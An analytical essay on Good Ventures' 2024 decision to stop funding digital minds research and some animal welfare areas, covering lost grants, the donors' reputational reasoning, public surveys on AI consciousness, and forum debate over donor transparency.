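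Habryka continued to name reputation as the main reason. In the Aceso Under Glass episode, he argued that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around the middle of 2023 or early 2024, and that this had tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. No one from Open Philanthropy took part in the episode. The hosts call it "pretty one sided" and say that Habryka was unhappy about this too. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

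Habryka was describing another man's motives, and as a grantee hurt by the decision, he had reason to see it in a poor light. But his account also depends on the donors having too little attention to spare. If they had had time to hear the case for each exception, a project that only looked risky could have been explained to them. Both men's accounts imply that a field that was hard to explain quickly was at a disadvantage, whatever its quality. They differ about what the donors feared would happen if they said yes.

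The money belonged to both Moskovitz and Tuna, but he wrote of "my personal view" and the effects of "my decisions". Tuna chairs the foundation's partner organisation and had recently been taking a closer interest in its grants. Moskovitz's comments do not show whether she shared his reasons for not funding the field, or how much of the decision was hers.

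## What grantees lost

Good Ventures had funded some digital minds research before it decided not to fund the field. In September 2021 it gave the Université de Montréal $210,552 for a project on AI consciousness and moral patienthood, according to Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. Two months later it gave $237,931 to Mila, a Montreal AI institute that was a partner in the research. Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* lists Muehlhauser, who had written the 2017 report on consciousness, as the grant's investigator. The money was for postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, also took part.

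The two grants totalled $448,483, less than 1 per cent of what Open Philanthropy committed to technical AI safety research in 2024 alone. They supported one piece of research in one city, so Good Ventures had little to withdraw from. The grants show that it had no fixed rule against the subject in 2021. But they are weak evidence of what Tuna and Moskovitz thought of it, because staff made many decisions on their own in those years and the couple may never have discussed grants of this size.

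### Money under other headings

Open Philanthropy classed both Montreal grants as work on risks from advanced AI. It had no separate category for digital minds, so its published focus areas do not show total funding for the field, and it probably funded some relevant work under other labels.

In March 2021, for instance, Rethink Priorities received $315,500 over two years to study moral patienthood and moral weight, meaning how much one being's welfare should count compared with another's. Open Philanthropy classed this as farm animal welfare and hoped the results would help it compare grants for different animals and set priorities across causes. Another grant, of $468,004, funded research on welfare and sentience, especially in poorly understood species. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Animal Welfare Research* dates it to September 2022. Both grants dealt with questions that also arise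 for software, but they were mainly about animals.

The hardest grant to classify is the $2.1 million that Rethink Priorities received in January 2024, five months before the decision. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities* lists six parts of the organisation that the money supported, including Worldview Investigations, the team that later developed the Digital Consciousness Model. It does not give an amount for each part, so some of the money may have paid for work on digital minds.

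The Center for AI Safety also received $1,433,000 in February 2023, mostly for a fellowship for philosophers. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* describes the fellows' subject as AI safety, so the grant should not be counted as digital minds funding, even if some fellows were interested in the moral status of AI systems.

These grants therefore total about $450,000 on a strict count, or about $4.8 million if related grants are included in full. The larger figure is certainly far too high, since most of that money was for animals, global health, surveys and AI safety. Even that is small for several years of giving by a foundation that granted more than half a billion dollars in 2023.

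At least one prominent digital minds group, New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, seems to have had no Open Philanthropy grant to lose. The centre brings together researchers on the moral status of animals and AI systems. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed nine grants to the university, on subjects including fish welfare, criminal sentencing and cybersecurity, but none for the centre. Jeff Sebo, the philosopher who convened the centre's workshop on the Digital Consciousness Model, also helped lead the university's Wild Animal Welfare Program, which did lose its funding.

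Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* records a $200,000 "exit grant" to the programme in July 2024, a month after the announcement. The programme had first received money in August 2022. According to NYU, at least one member of staff worked for both the programme and the centre, so a cut to one could have affected the other, but the grant records don't show that it did.

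### Wild Animal Initiative

Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that conducts and funds research on the welfare of wild animals, lost its largest donor because of the decision. It has published more about the consequences than any other grantee.

In July 2023, Wild Animal Initiative (2023) announced $6 million from Open Philanthropy for its general operations and its own grants to scientists. Open Philanthropy's *Wild Animal Initiative academic field building* records a grant of only $2.5 million, for regrants and fellowships. This record most likely covers only part of the total the charity announced. The charity said the $6 million would last three years, until the end of June 2026. That is $2 million a year, about half its budget.

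In its appeal to donors after the decision, Wild Animal Initiative reported that Open Philanthropy would pay the rest of the $6 million but would make no further grants. The charity therefore lost the renewal it had expected. Its income from other sources had already fallen from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023, which it blamed mostly on a delayed decision by another grantmaker. It set out to raise $240,000 by the end of 2024 from people giving $10,000 or less, partly so that it would never again depend so heavily on one source.

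Later that year The Navigation Fund, a foundation launched in 2023, made a non-binding commitment to support, through 2026, every recurring grantee that Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme could no longer fund. Wild Animal Initiative would get about $1 million to cover the last six months of 2026. New York University's programme, whose money from Open Philanthropy ran until August 2025, would get about $200,000 a year for roughly another year and a half.

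If The Navigation Fund gave what it had promised, Wild Animal Initiative would receive as much from large donors through the end of 2026 as it would have if Good Ventures had kept its funding at the same level. But Wild Animal Initiative had already decided to give scientists $670,000 in grants in 2025 instead of $2 million, because it did not know whether it could keep the programme going without Open Philanthropy.

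The charity had explained in its appeal that if it spent at the old rate until the money ran out, it would then have to halve its budget all at once. Cutting early would make its reserves last longer and give it more time to find donors. Grants to outside scientists were the easiest expense to cut because the charity could reduce them without dismissing its staff.

The first people to lose funding were probably researchers who had never dealt with Good Ventures. Between 2021 and July 2023, the charity distributed a little over $1.3 million among 42 projects. The planned reduction for 2025 was also about $1.3 million, enough for about 40 more projects at the same average. None of those projects would appear in a list of grants that Good Ventures ended.

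Wild Animal Initiative has done better than it feared. Late in 2024 it still needed $2.68 million to meet its $3.78 million budget for 2025, and it expected to fall $2.24 million short if it raised only what it had raised over the same period a year before. Wild Animal Initiative (2025) reported a 2025 budget of $3,772,000, almost exactly the target. It was also within $267,000 of funding a larger 2026 budget that included two new staff members, and it had received its first grants from foundations outside EA. Its executive director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, had thought The Navigation Fund would more likely than not extend its support through 2027, but less likely than not continue it through 2028. If he was right, the published figures stop before the support is likely to end.

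### Shrimp, insects and Rethink Priorities

A few months after the announcement, an EA Forum user asked, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The user hoped the answers would show donors where the funding gaps were.

Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that helps producers stun shrimp before slaughter, said Open Philanthropy supplied 80 to 90 per cent of its funding. The Open Philanthropy grant ran to the end of 2025, and The Navigation Fund's commitment would add about a year. The Arthropoda Foundation, which supports scientists working on insect sentience and welfare, was founded partly to address the funding gap and had not yet replaced all the money.

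Rethink Priorities lost part of its funding. Waldhorn (2024), in *Rethink Priorities Animal Welfare Department*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had supported most of the organisation's work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund had agreed to sustain the insect research through 2026, but the other invertebrate work and further wild animal projects had no such guarantee. Open Philanthropy would keep supporting the core work on farmed animals at the same level, provided none of the money went to invertebrate or wild animal projects.

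Wild Animal Initiative, by contrast, stated that Rethink Priorities had not been receiving money from Open Philanthropy for its wild animal programme. The two accounts could both be true. Waldhorn gave a single figure for invertebrates and wild animals together, and she later called wild animal welfare the least funded part of her department's work, so "most" of the combined total might have been for invertebrate research. If the two accounts do conflict, Rethink Priorities is the better authority on its own income.

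Other donors also helped, though they gave much less. In the second half of 2025, the Animal Welfare Fund, which distributes donations from many people in the EA movement, gave Rethink Priorities $214,678 to fund someone to lead its programme on neglected animals. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* puts the fund's total grants in that period at $944,428, less than half of what Open Philanthropy had been giving Wild Animal Initiative every year. Without The Navigation Fund, the animal groups would have had to find several donors of this size at once.

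### Grants that nobody made

Rethink Priorities was also the only organisation in the forum discussion to report losing funding for digital minds work. The person who replied on its behalf wrote that, in "my albeit speculative estimation", the change at Good Ventures had cost it significant funding for digital sentience. It had since raised some money for the work, but no donor had made a long-term commitment.

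The same answer was specific about insects, naming a replacement donor and an end date, but it gave no sum, grant or date for digital sentience. This is what one would expect if the organisation had been hoping for money it never received, because an organisation knows when a donor declines to renew a grant but has to guess what the donor might have given for something new.

Rethink Priorities' later finances do not show how much, if anything, it lost. According to Davis (2025), the organisation's early research on digital consciousness began with unrestricted donations, which donors give without specifying a project. The research continued after June 2024. Davis estimated that the Worldview Investigations team would spend $825,000 in 2025 and had $445,000 in hand at the end of September, enough for about six and a half months. He thought the team could use another $2 million by the end of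 2026. But the team also studies how to compare causes, and Davis did not give a separate figure for digital minds or for what the team would have spent with Good Ventures' support.

The field's loss is the amount Good Ventures would have given, minus whatever other donors gave because it stayed out. The published figures support very different estimates of what Good Ventures would have given. The Montreal grants, spread over the period from September 2021 to the decision, come to about $160,000 a year. If Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted only to continue on that scale, the field lost very little from the refusal.

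But Berger had described digital minds as a possible new focus area, and Open Philanthropy's planned programme on economic growth had at least $10 million a year, about 60 times the Montreal rate. Neither figure is a good forecast of spending on digital minds. Exploring an area usually costs much less than running an established programme, and staff might have spent a year on digital minds and found little worth funding. The gap between the figures shows only how much the grantees' loss depends on what staff would have recommended, and Open Philanthropy has not published a plan or budget for the area.

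Estimating what other donors gave as a result is no easier. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, announced new funding for the field in 2025 with The Navigation Fund and another partner. Some of that money might have come anyway. Some donors might even have given more if Good Ventures had funded the field too, because a large funder's presence can reassure others that a strange subject is worth their attention.

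Wild Animal Initiative had unrecorded losses as well. Besides the $2 million a year, it had expected Open Philanthropy to increase its support for New York University and to fund new projects, perhaps including a field trial of contraception for wild rodents. That was a guess, but the charity could base it on the gradual increase in Open Philanthropy's funding for wild animal welfare since 2019. Digital minds researchers could base any expectations only on a couple of grants from 2021 and a report that staff were interested.

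Supporters of the field could easily overstate the loss by assuming that Good Ventures would have funded every promising proposal. They could also overlook projects that people gave up before applying, which, unlike rejected applications, usually leave no record. A philosopher who read Berger's post in June 2024, for example, had little reason to spend weeks on an application that Good Ventures would not consider, and might have taken a job in another subject instead.

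The question in the forum discussion was whether organisations had lost funding and managed to replace it. No group devoted solely to digital minds replied, but a group that had never received money from Good Ventures would have had nothing to report, even if it had hoped for a grant.

### What grantees knew about the reasons

Most grantees learned of the donors' reasons second-hand. Wild Animal Initiative wrote that several sources had assured it that Open Philanthropy still considered its work effective and its cause important. The group understood the change as solely a decision by Good Ventures' board to concentrate on fewer areas, those that Open Philanthropy had worked on longer and that the board was "more bought into".

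The first part is useful evidence about the advisers, and it agrees with Berger's account that the staff had not judged the abandoned areas to be poor. EA Funds' *April to June 2025* likewise describes Open Philanthropy as having "had to exit" wild animal welfare, wording that suggests it was acting on instructions. But the charity could not know from these assurances what Tuna and Moskovitz believed. Its explanation closely follows the foundation's announcement, including the ambiguous phrase about being bought in, so it is not independent support for that announcement.

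Grantees could be unsure even which decision had affected them, as one reply shows. Leaf, a programme for high-school students, was short of money partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community-building work with minors. Its director gave this in answer to the question about Good Ventures, but attributed the policy to Open Philanthropy. The policy might have been one of the exits or a separate choice by staff.

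Grantees also had reasons to be careful about what they wrote. Rethink Priorities had lost some of its funding from Open Philanthropy but still depended on it for a good deal. In 2025 Open Philanthropy commissioned reports from it, supported its surveys on public attitudes to AI, and offered to match up to $400,000 in donations to its global health work. An organisation in this position can safely report that a grant has ended, but it takes a risk if it speculates publicly that the donors feared ridicule or never understood the research. Even the reader who asked the forum question added a postscript saying it was not a dig at Good Ventures.

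Caution of this kind would make grantees say too little about motives, but fundraising could lead them to stress their losses. When readers celebrated The Navigation Fund's rescue, Shorb was delighted too, but he said openly that he had kept his post restrained because he was "really worried" that people would conclude everything was fine. His worry was fair, since the new money covered only six months. Still, he was choosing his tone with donors in mind, so his figures deserve more weight than the mood of the appeal.

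A commenter on Shorb's post wrote that The Navigation Fund had not published a list of the groups it was helping because, as they understood it, one of the groups thought being named would be a public relations risk. The commenter did not explain what the group was afraid of. Readers could work out most of the list from Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants by looking for recurring recipients in its farm animal programme that did not work on farmed vertebrates.

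Rethink Priorities soon had to defend a funding decision of its own. A reader, Vasco Grilo, noticed that it spent none of its unrestricted money on wild animals, and inferred that its leaders thought other work was more cost-effective. Hannah Tookey, who raises funds for the organisation, replied under Waldhorn's post that the allocation did not reflect any such view. Only about 11 per cent of the organisation's money was unrestricted, and more than nine-tenths of that went on finance, operations and other shared needs. That left roughly 1 per cent of its funding to move freely between causes. Many people drew the same inference about Good Ventures as Grilo did about Rethink Priorities. Tookey too had a reason to be tactful, since she was trying to raise money for wild animals.

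## Whether digital minds work carries a reputational cost

Moskovitz told the forum that reputation was only part of his concern, alongside his limited time and energy. Outsiders can check the reputational part most easily, though, because press coverage and public opinion leave a record.

Digital minds research could harm the reputation of the donor, of AI safety, or of the research field, and evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about the others. For example, a newspaper might ridicule a donor for funding this research without making legislators less worried about AI. The first harm Moskovitz named, in the *Terminator* remark he later withdrew, was to AI safety.

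### The dispute over past coverage

One participant in the June 2024 discussion thought that most, and perhaps all, of the hostile coverage of EA over the previous year had concerned areas that Good Ventures would keep funding, and could think of only one possible exception, Wytham Abbey. After some readers voted to disagree, the commenter did a quick web search and reported finding a few "minor off hand remarks about digital sentience", but far more criticism of work on existential risk from AI, FTX and billionaire philanthropy. The commenter granted that the abandoned areas might still be risky.

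The lack of coverage is good evidence against the view that digital minds research had already embarrassed the movement. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if Good Ventures had opened a programme, because in 2024 there was almost nothing to criticise. That year Open Philanthropy committed about 300 times the annual value of the Montreal grants to technical AI safety. If journalists criticised grants in proportion to their size, a quick search could easily miss the few articles on digital minds. But journalists also like subjects that are easy to mock, as Wytham Abbey was, so the lack of coverage is slightly stronger evidence than this comparison suggests.

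Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention. "I come from the 'less is less' school of PR," he wrote. Funding fewer things gives critics fewer targets, but dropping an area that nobody has criticised does not reduce existing criticism. For digital minds, his argument therefore depends on a prediction that criticism would have come later, and he gave no grounds for that prediction. The same reasoning would also justify refusing any other new field.

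Habryka replied that there would also be less positive attention. He believed that EA's stranger interests had helped attract other wealthy donors, including the technology entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin, Jed McCaleb and Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive. He had the impression that EA had become less appealing to other funders while Good Ventures was expanding into more areas, and he thought the two were related. Both men knew some of the people concerned, but neither gave evidence that would show who was right. They may both have been right, since a grant that puts off one donor can attract another.

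Another commenter, Nick Laing, offered the only direct report of how outsiders reacted. When he mentioned research on the welfare of future AI minds to highly educated friends outside EA, they found it very strange that anyone spent money on it, and often flatly disagreed that anyone should. He could easily imagine a hostile article accusing rich people in Silicon Valley of putting their digital hobby ahead of millions of real minds suffering now. Laing called the risk "smallish but significant" and said his evidence was anecdotal.

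Habryka answered that a critic can make anything sound bad, and that inventing an insult does not predict real damage to a reputation. He was right about the imagined article, which shows only that it would be easy to write. Laing's friends are better evidence, although they were few and had heard about the research from him. Laing added that they objected to it more than to other EA projects he had described. If they had disliked everything about EA, their reaction would give a donor no reason to avoid digital minds in particular.

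His friends' complaint, however, was about priorities. That complaint would embarrass a donor who claims to do as much good as possible, and perhaps EA as a whole, but it has little to do with whether people think AI safety is about conscious robots.

### Press criticism before June 2024

Nobody seems to have counted how often journalists criticised EA or its donors over digital minds before the decision. The easily found examples concern AI consciousness more generally and may not be typical.

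The best-known controversy over digital minds began in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA had developed subjective experience. Google later fired him. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) recall in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* that some writers dismissed the claim as premature, while others criticised it as a distraction from more pressing risks of AI. They cite articles in *The Atlantic*, *Wired* and *Slate*.

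This episode showed that talk of conscious software could attract a lot of scorn. But the critics were responding to an employee's claim about his company's product. A philosopher who asks how anyone could tell whether a machine is conscious has not claimed that one is, and so is harder to ridicule. Still, a donor would have had some reason to expect hurried readers to miss the difference. The complaint about distraction also applies at least as much to a grant as to an engineer's claim, because money spent on one question is not available for another.

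In the known attacks on Moskovitz, San Franciscans blamed him for a district attorney, and outsiders associated him with Bankman-Fried. Some press coverage before June 2024 was hostile to claims of AI consciousness, but there is no clear example from that period of anyone attacking him over the subject.

### What surveys have found

Dreksler and her colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers between 8 and 30 May 2024, just before the decision. They recruited the adults through the online platform Prolific to match the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The researchers were about 6 per cent of those who received an invitation. The survey defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain.

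Few members of the public thought subjective experience in AI was impossible. Their median estimates were a 5 per cent chance that some AI system already had it, 30 per cent that one would by 2034 and 60 per cent by 2100. The AI researchers' medians were similar, at 1, 25 and 70 per cent. These answers give little support to a donor's fear that ordinary people would laugh at the question.

Both groups of respondents were divided over whether to protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for the systems' own sake. Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for protecting these systems than for protecting animals or the environment, and about as much as for protecting businesses. People can consider a subject reasonable and still give it a low priority, as Laing's friends may have done.

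The Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to other beings, has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans since 2021. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58 per cent in 2021 and 62 per cent in 2023. In November and December 2024, 66 per cent supported a ban in a nationally representative sample recruited through the polling company Ipsos, compared with 57 per cent in a separate sample from Prolific (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

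| Survey | Date | Sample of US adults | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 825, Prolific | 31% |
| AIMS | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,510, Prolific | 57% |
| AIMS | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,099, Ipsos | 66% |

The first two figures come from the same platform about six months apart, yet they differ by 26 percentage points. Part of the difference arises because the AIMS figures leave out people with no opinion and include those who only "somewhat agree". In the May survey, 31 per cent agreed with a government ban and 41 per cent disagreed, so support among people who took a side was 43 per cent, still well below 57 per cent. The rest of the gap probably reflects the wording of the questions, which suggests that many people have not made up their minds.

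Someone who wants to ban sentient AI may still take research into AI sentience seriously. They may think sentient AI is possible and dangerous, and enforcing a ban would require some way of recognising it. But they might also be suspicious of anyone who seems to side with the machines. The figures are compatible with either attitude.

Other answers were more sympathetic. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, though only 38 per cent supported legal rights for them. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues concluded that the most common view was that future AIs could be conscious and should receive some moral consideration if they were. They also warned that a similar Sentience Institute survey on factory farming had failed to replicate. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that a hypothetical being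 deserves respect, and few can have thought about the matter for long.

People who follow the subject closely have misjudged the public before. The Sentience Institute's researchers recorded their predictions before the 2021 survey, and Pauketat and colleagues call the moral concern it found surprisingly high. In March 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus tried to guess the 2021 answers and also underestimated support for legal rights for sentient AI. Moskovitz may have made the same mistake when he judged how digital minds research would look to outsiders.

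Newer polling adds little. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that about 68 per cent of 1,000 American adults polled on 11 May 2026 agreed that non-human entities can experience feelings. The question gave animals, nature and robots as examples, so a respondent thinking only of dogs would have agreed.

None of these surveys included a question about spending charitable money on the welfare of AI systems. Laing's friends objected to exactly that, so his anecdote, though weak evidence, covers something the polls do not.

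### The effect on AI safety

The worry about *Terminator* is that research on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety is about machines becoming conscious, and that they would then take AI safety less seriously.

In the May 2024 survey, 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. Each respondent saw only half of these statements, so the public figure comes from about 400 people and has a margin of error of roughly five points. It may slightly understate agreement nationwide, since Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific users saw less risk in AI than the nationally representative sample did.

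Many Americans, then, already connected consciousness with danger, as Moskovitz supposed. They did so after decades of films about rebellious robots, and when hardly anyone was funding digital minds research. A small academic field might strengthen that connection, or make no noticeable difference because the belief was already common.

The second part is more doubtful. Somebody who thinks conscious machines are dangerous, and expects them within a lifetime, has more reason to want precautions. In the same survey, 66 per cent of the public agreed that governments should now regulate AI systems with subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues could not tell whether people wanted precautions for the sake of humans, AI systems or both. The confusion Moskovitz described might therefore win AI safety some public support but reduce its credibility with experts, who would notice that the public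 had a bad reason for its support.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing people the same short argument that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. They would tell a random half of the readers that the organisation behind it also funds research into whether AI systems are conscious, and the other half that it also funds some unrelated science. If the first group found the argument less convincing, Moskovitz's worry would have some support. No such experiment seems to have been published, so the specific harm he first named remains untested. Even a clear result from the general public might not hold for legislators and their staff, whose opinion matters more to AI safety organisations.

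### Public standing in 2025 and 2026

The subject became much more prominent after the decision, largely because an AI company took it up. By October 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had hired a researcher, Kyle Fish, to work on AI welfare. The first issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter, which looks back at 2025, reports that Anthropic later had an outside group, Eleos AI Research, assess the welfare of one of its models, and discussed welfare in the documents it publishes about new models. The company also introduced what the newsletter calls a "bail button" for distressed behaviour.

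Other institutions moved in the same direction. Google researchers organised a conference on AI consciousness three years after the company fired Lemoine. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers added risks to non-human welfare to those that developers should consider. The newsletter's writers work in the field and have an interest in showing that it is growing, but these are specific events rather than the writers' opinions.

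Anthropic's conduct is useful evidence about whether digital minds work damages AI safety's credibility, because the company presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. It would have had a great deal to lose if talking about machine consciousness made warnings about AI sound foolish, yet it expanded the work. Its leaders presumably judged the reputational risk acceptable, though they may have been wrong. They may also have expected benefits that a foundation would not get, such as recruits, or publicity for a product remarkable enough that people ask whether it is conscious.

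In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called AI welfare research "premature, and frankly dangerous". He warned against "seemingly conscious" AI, which gives people the illusion that it is a person, and wrote that there was "zero evidence" that today's systems are conscious. Robert Long, a philosopher who studies AI welfare, replied that the research Suleyman cited had in fact found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future.

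Suleyman's objection differs from the one Moskovitz had anticipated. Suleyman worried that people would believe in machine consciousness too readily and be hurt by it. By then *The New York Times* and others were reporting on "AI psychosis", in which chatbot users develop delusions, for instance that the program is conscious or divine. In 2022 the obvious risk for a donor was looking silly. By late 2025 a critic could also accuse the donor of encouraging a harmful belief. That is a more serious charge, though a critic who makes it also assumes that the subject matters.

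Mark MacCarthy argued in an article for the Brookings Institution, a respectable Washington think tank, that other problems deserved society's scarce resources more. Laing's friends had told him something similar, but with ridicule.

One headline comes nearer to the association that Moskovitz feared. The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public Distrust* (2026) put a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, next to a poll in which 79 per cent of Americans favoured government regulation of AI. The headline links consciousness with distrust, but the poll does not show that one caused the other. Many people in AI safety would also welcome that level of support for regulation.

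This later history can't show what would have happened in 2024. A foundation that funded digital minds research then would have been more conspicuous than one that funded it after Anthropic had, because journalists had fewer others to write about. The donors may have been right to expect harm to their reputation, and the risk may have fallen by the time they reconsidered.

### Attacks on the donor

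Political critics of Moskovitz and Tuna still focused on other subjects. The Fox News report on criminal justice grants used the name Coefficient Giving, so it appeared after Good Ventures had said it was open to funding digital minds work. By then, critics could have cited machine consciousness as an example of the couple's eccentricity.

This single case proves little about future attacks. Good Ventures' change of position had appeared in a comment on a specialist forum, where a political reporter could easily have missed it. But the focus on criminal justice makes sense, because voters already disagree fiercely about crime and prosecutors, so an attack on a donor's grants in that area has a ready audience. The moral status of AI is not yet a comparable issue in party politics.

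If Moskovitz mainly feared political attack, it was odd to give up digital minds research while continuing with national political work. His rule about conviction and pain explains the choice better, because even slight harm to his reputation could be enough to exclude digital minds if his conviction was also low. Evidence that the harm was slight therefore does not show that reputation played no part.

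### Harm to the field itself

Digital minds researchers have their own reasons to worry about publicity. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) predicts that a movement to protect AI welfare would probably provoke a backlash. It cites the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and David Papineau, who expect a "moral crisis" in which passionate believers in AI consciousness confront sceptics who think the believers are neglecting human beings. If the debate becomes polarised, both sides are more likely to adopt mistaken views, and the confusion could last for decades.

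A very large donor could make this worse, because a question that few people have thought about may become partisan once they learn who is funding the research, and Moskovitz already had political enemies. Protecting researchers from his reputation would have been a respectable reason for Good Ventures to leave the field to someone less controversial, but he did not give it as his reason for hoping another funder would step in.

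The same paper also gives a reason to fund the research early. It predicts that the way AI is developing will lead people to attribute consciousness to systems that lack it, and it argues that public discussion should be well informed from the start. A donor who stays out does not prevent this confusion, since chatbots can convince users that they are conscious whether or not anyone funds the research. Careful research might also protect AI safety by giving journalists and officials sensible people to consult.

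The reputational cost may depend largely on how researchers present themselves. One participant in the 2024 discussion said that the movement's early ideas about wild animal welfare had sounded alarming, but that Wild Animal Initiative now struck most outsiders as an ordinary scientific research group. The Montreal project, with its postdoctoral researchers and workshops, would probably have looked just as ordinary. But a donor who funded it might still have to answer for work that would not look ordinary, such as a campaign for the legal rights of chatbots.

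## How the community judged the decision

Hardly anyone on the forum denied that Tuna and Moskovitz could spend their money as they liked. People disagreed about what a donor owes to a field with few other funders. Some wanted an explanation or a slower departure, and others thought one couple's preferences had too much influence over which questions anyone could study. One commenter observed that Moskovitz gave more to the commenter's favourite causes than anyone else in the world, yet he was the donor EAs complained about most often.

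### Areas and reasons

Critics wanted Good Ventures to list the areas it was leaving and explain why, because its reasons might also trouble the next funder. One commenter argued this at length but did not expect an answer, supposing that the donors had no time to write one. The same commenter felt that Open Philanthropy's recent public statements seemed "carefully crafted" to look good while saying only true things, and found Moskovitz's own comments more straightforward.

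Berger had named only digital minds, so the complaint about the missing list applies less to that area. Anyone who wanted to fund the research knew that Good Ventures would not and knew whom to contact, but did not know why Good Ventures had decided against it. Another commenter found it strange that Berger named no other area, since a donor interested in wild animals or invertebrates would not have learned from his post that those fields needed money.

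Moskovitz objected to giving more detail because he thought each detail would start another argument. He imagined being asked why Good Ventures had not communicated more thoroughly on the forum, and answered, "Because we've communicated on the forum before". This is a better defence of withholding reasons than of withholding the list. People could still have disputed the boundaries in a bare list, but they were already disputing them with worse information.

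One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy's staff would describe the grants they would have recommended without the new policy. Such a list would have helped other donors without disclosing anything about Moskovitz's motives. Open Philanthropy did something similar in private. In November 2024, Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that his colleagues working on catastrophic risks had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the past year. Some of it went to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. Private referrals help grantees whom staff already know and like, but they don't help a small donor looking for neglected work or a researcher deciding what to study.

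Moskovitz's defenders thought the critics were applying the rationalists' rules of discussion, which prize explicit reasoning, to a man who had reasons not to follow them, since dishonest outsiders could quote him far less charitably than anyone on the forum would. One defender added that the main donor to most movements would never have spent hours answering criticism. That is probably true, and his answers were unusually frank. But they mostly explained why he wanted to do less, and other donors still had to work out which areas he was leaving.

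In a reply to Muehlhauser, a commenter named Jason made the most careful argument for openness. He thought it unfair to criticise donors for declining work that conflicts with their values. But he argued that a funder this important to a field has to be fairly open about what it will not fund, so that others can adjust. For example, someone who learned that Good Ventures would not fund a niche might stop working in it, take a well-paid job and donate to the niche instead.

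When Jason wrote about right-of-centre AI policy, Muehlhauser replied that the news should not change people's plans much, because other donors had millions of dollars ready for good proposals. No one could have given digital minds researchers that assurance in June 2024, when Berger was still asking donors to come forward.

### Notice

Jason had also worried in June that the exits were too quick, since Berger had apologised for an unpleasant surprise. He thought a large funder owed organisations patience when it left a field, especially if their work was not the reason, because its earlier choices had usually helped put them in their position. He did not think past grants bind a funder to make more. He compared this to American layoff rules, which require more notice when many workers lose their jobs together, because they will all be looking for similar work in the same place. Grantees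 in an abandoned sub-cause likewise have to approach the same few donors at once.

Jason had been consistent about this. He had once criticised GiveWell for ending one of its charity designations too abruptly. Others had complained that Open Philanthropy was too slow to drop grantees.

Open Philanthropy let existing grants run on, so the animal groups whose grants are known had about one to two years before the money stopped. That is reasonable notice by most standards, though two years is not long for a research charity that has to replace half its income.

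The argument hardly applies to digital minds, because Good Ventures had never made grants in that area and so had none to give notice about. The nearest equivalent was to tell researchers early, before they spent months on proposals, and Berger did that in his post.

### A donor's freedom when there is only one

Some readers came to think the decision was healthy. The person who had found Open Philanthropy's statements too carefully crafted first felt that something was going wrong, but changed their mind after reading Moskovitz's comments. They thought projects should have backers who wholeheartedly believe in them, and that a donor who finds an area a constant headache is unlikely to. They thought the best of the abandoned work would probably attract people who believed in it more, but worried that some excellent projects would fail first.

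This defence depends on the existence of other donors, and in 2024 there were none of similar size. A commenter that autumn noted that Metaculus forecasters gave a 43 per cent chance that another donor on the scale of Good Ventures in 2020 would appear in the EA world in 2026.

Habryka held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for the shortage. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which were meant to help other rich people give money away. He said that Open Philanthropy declined to support these projects and that its staff repeatedly discouraged him from working on them. Another participant was puzzled, because Jaan Tallinn was already paying for grants through the projects and seemed the natural person to cover their costs. Habryka explained that he had wanted money for development and operations, so that more donors could use the system. He conceded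 that the refusal was "not a crazy decision" and said the discouragement had done more harm.

Much of the discouragement Habryka described came from casual conversations with staff and people close to them, so it is hard to check. But Moskovitz did not dispute it. He was sorry to hear it, agreed that they had lost valuable time, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". While FTX was giving, he had believed that multiple donors would emerge. Others blamed senior EAs in general for relying on two funders and for discouraging people from earning money to donate. If Habryka's account is right, it weakens the advice to let someone else fund the work, since the donor's own advisers had made it harder for other funders to emerge.

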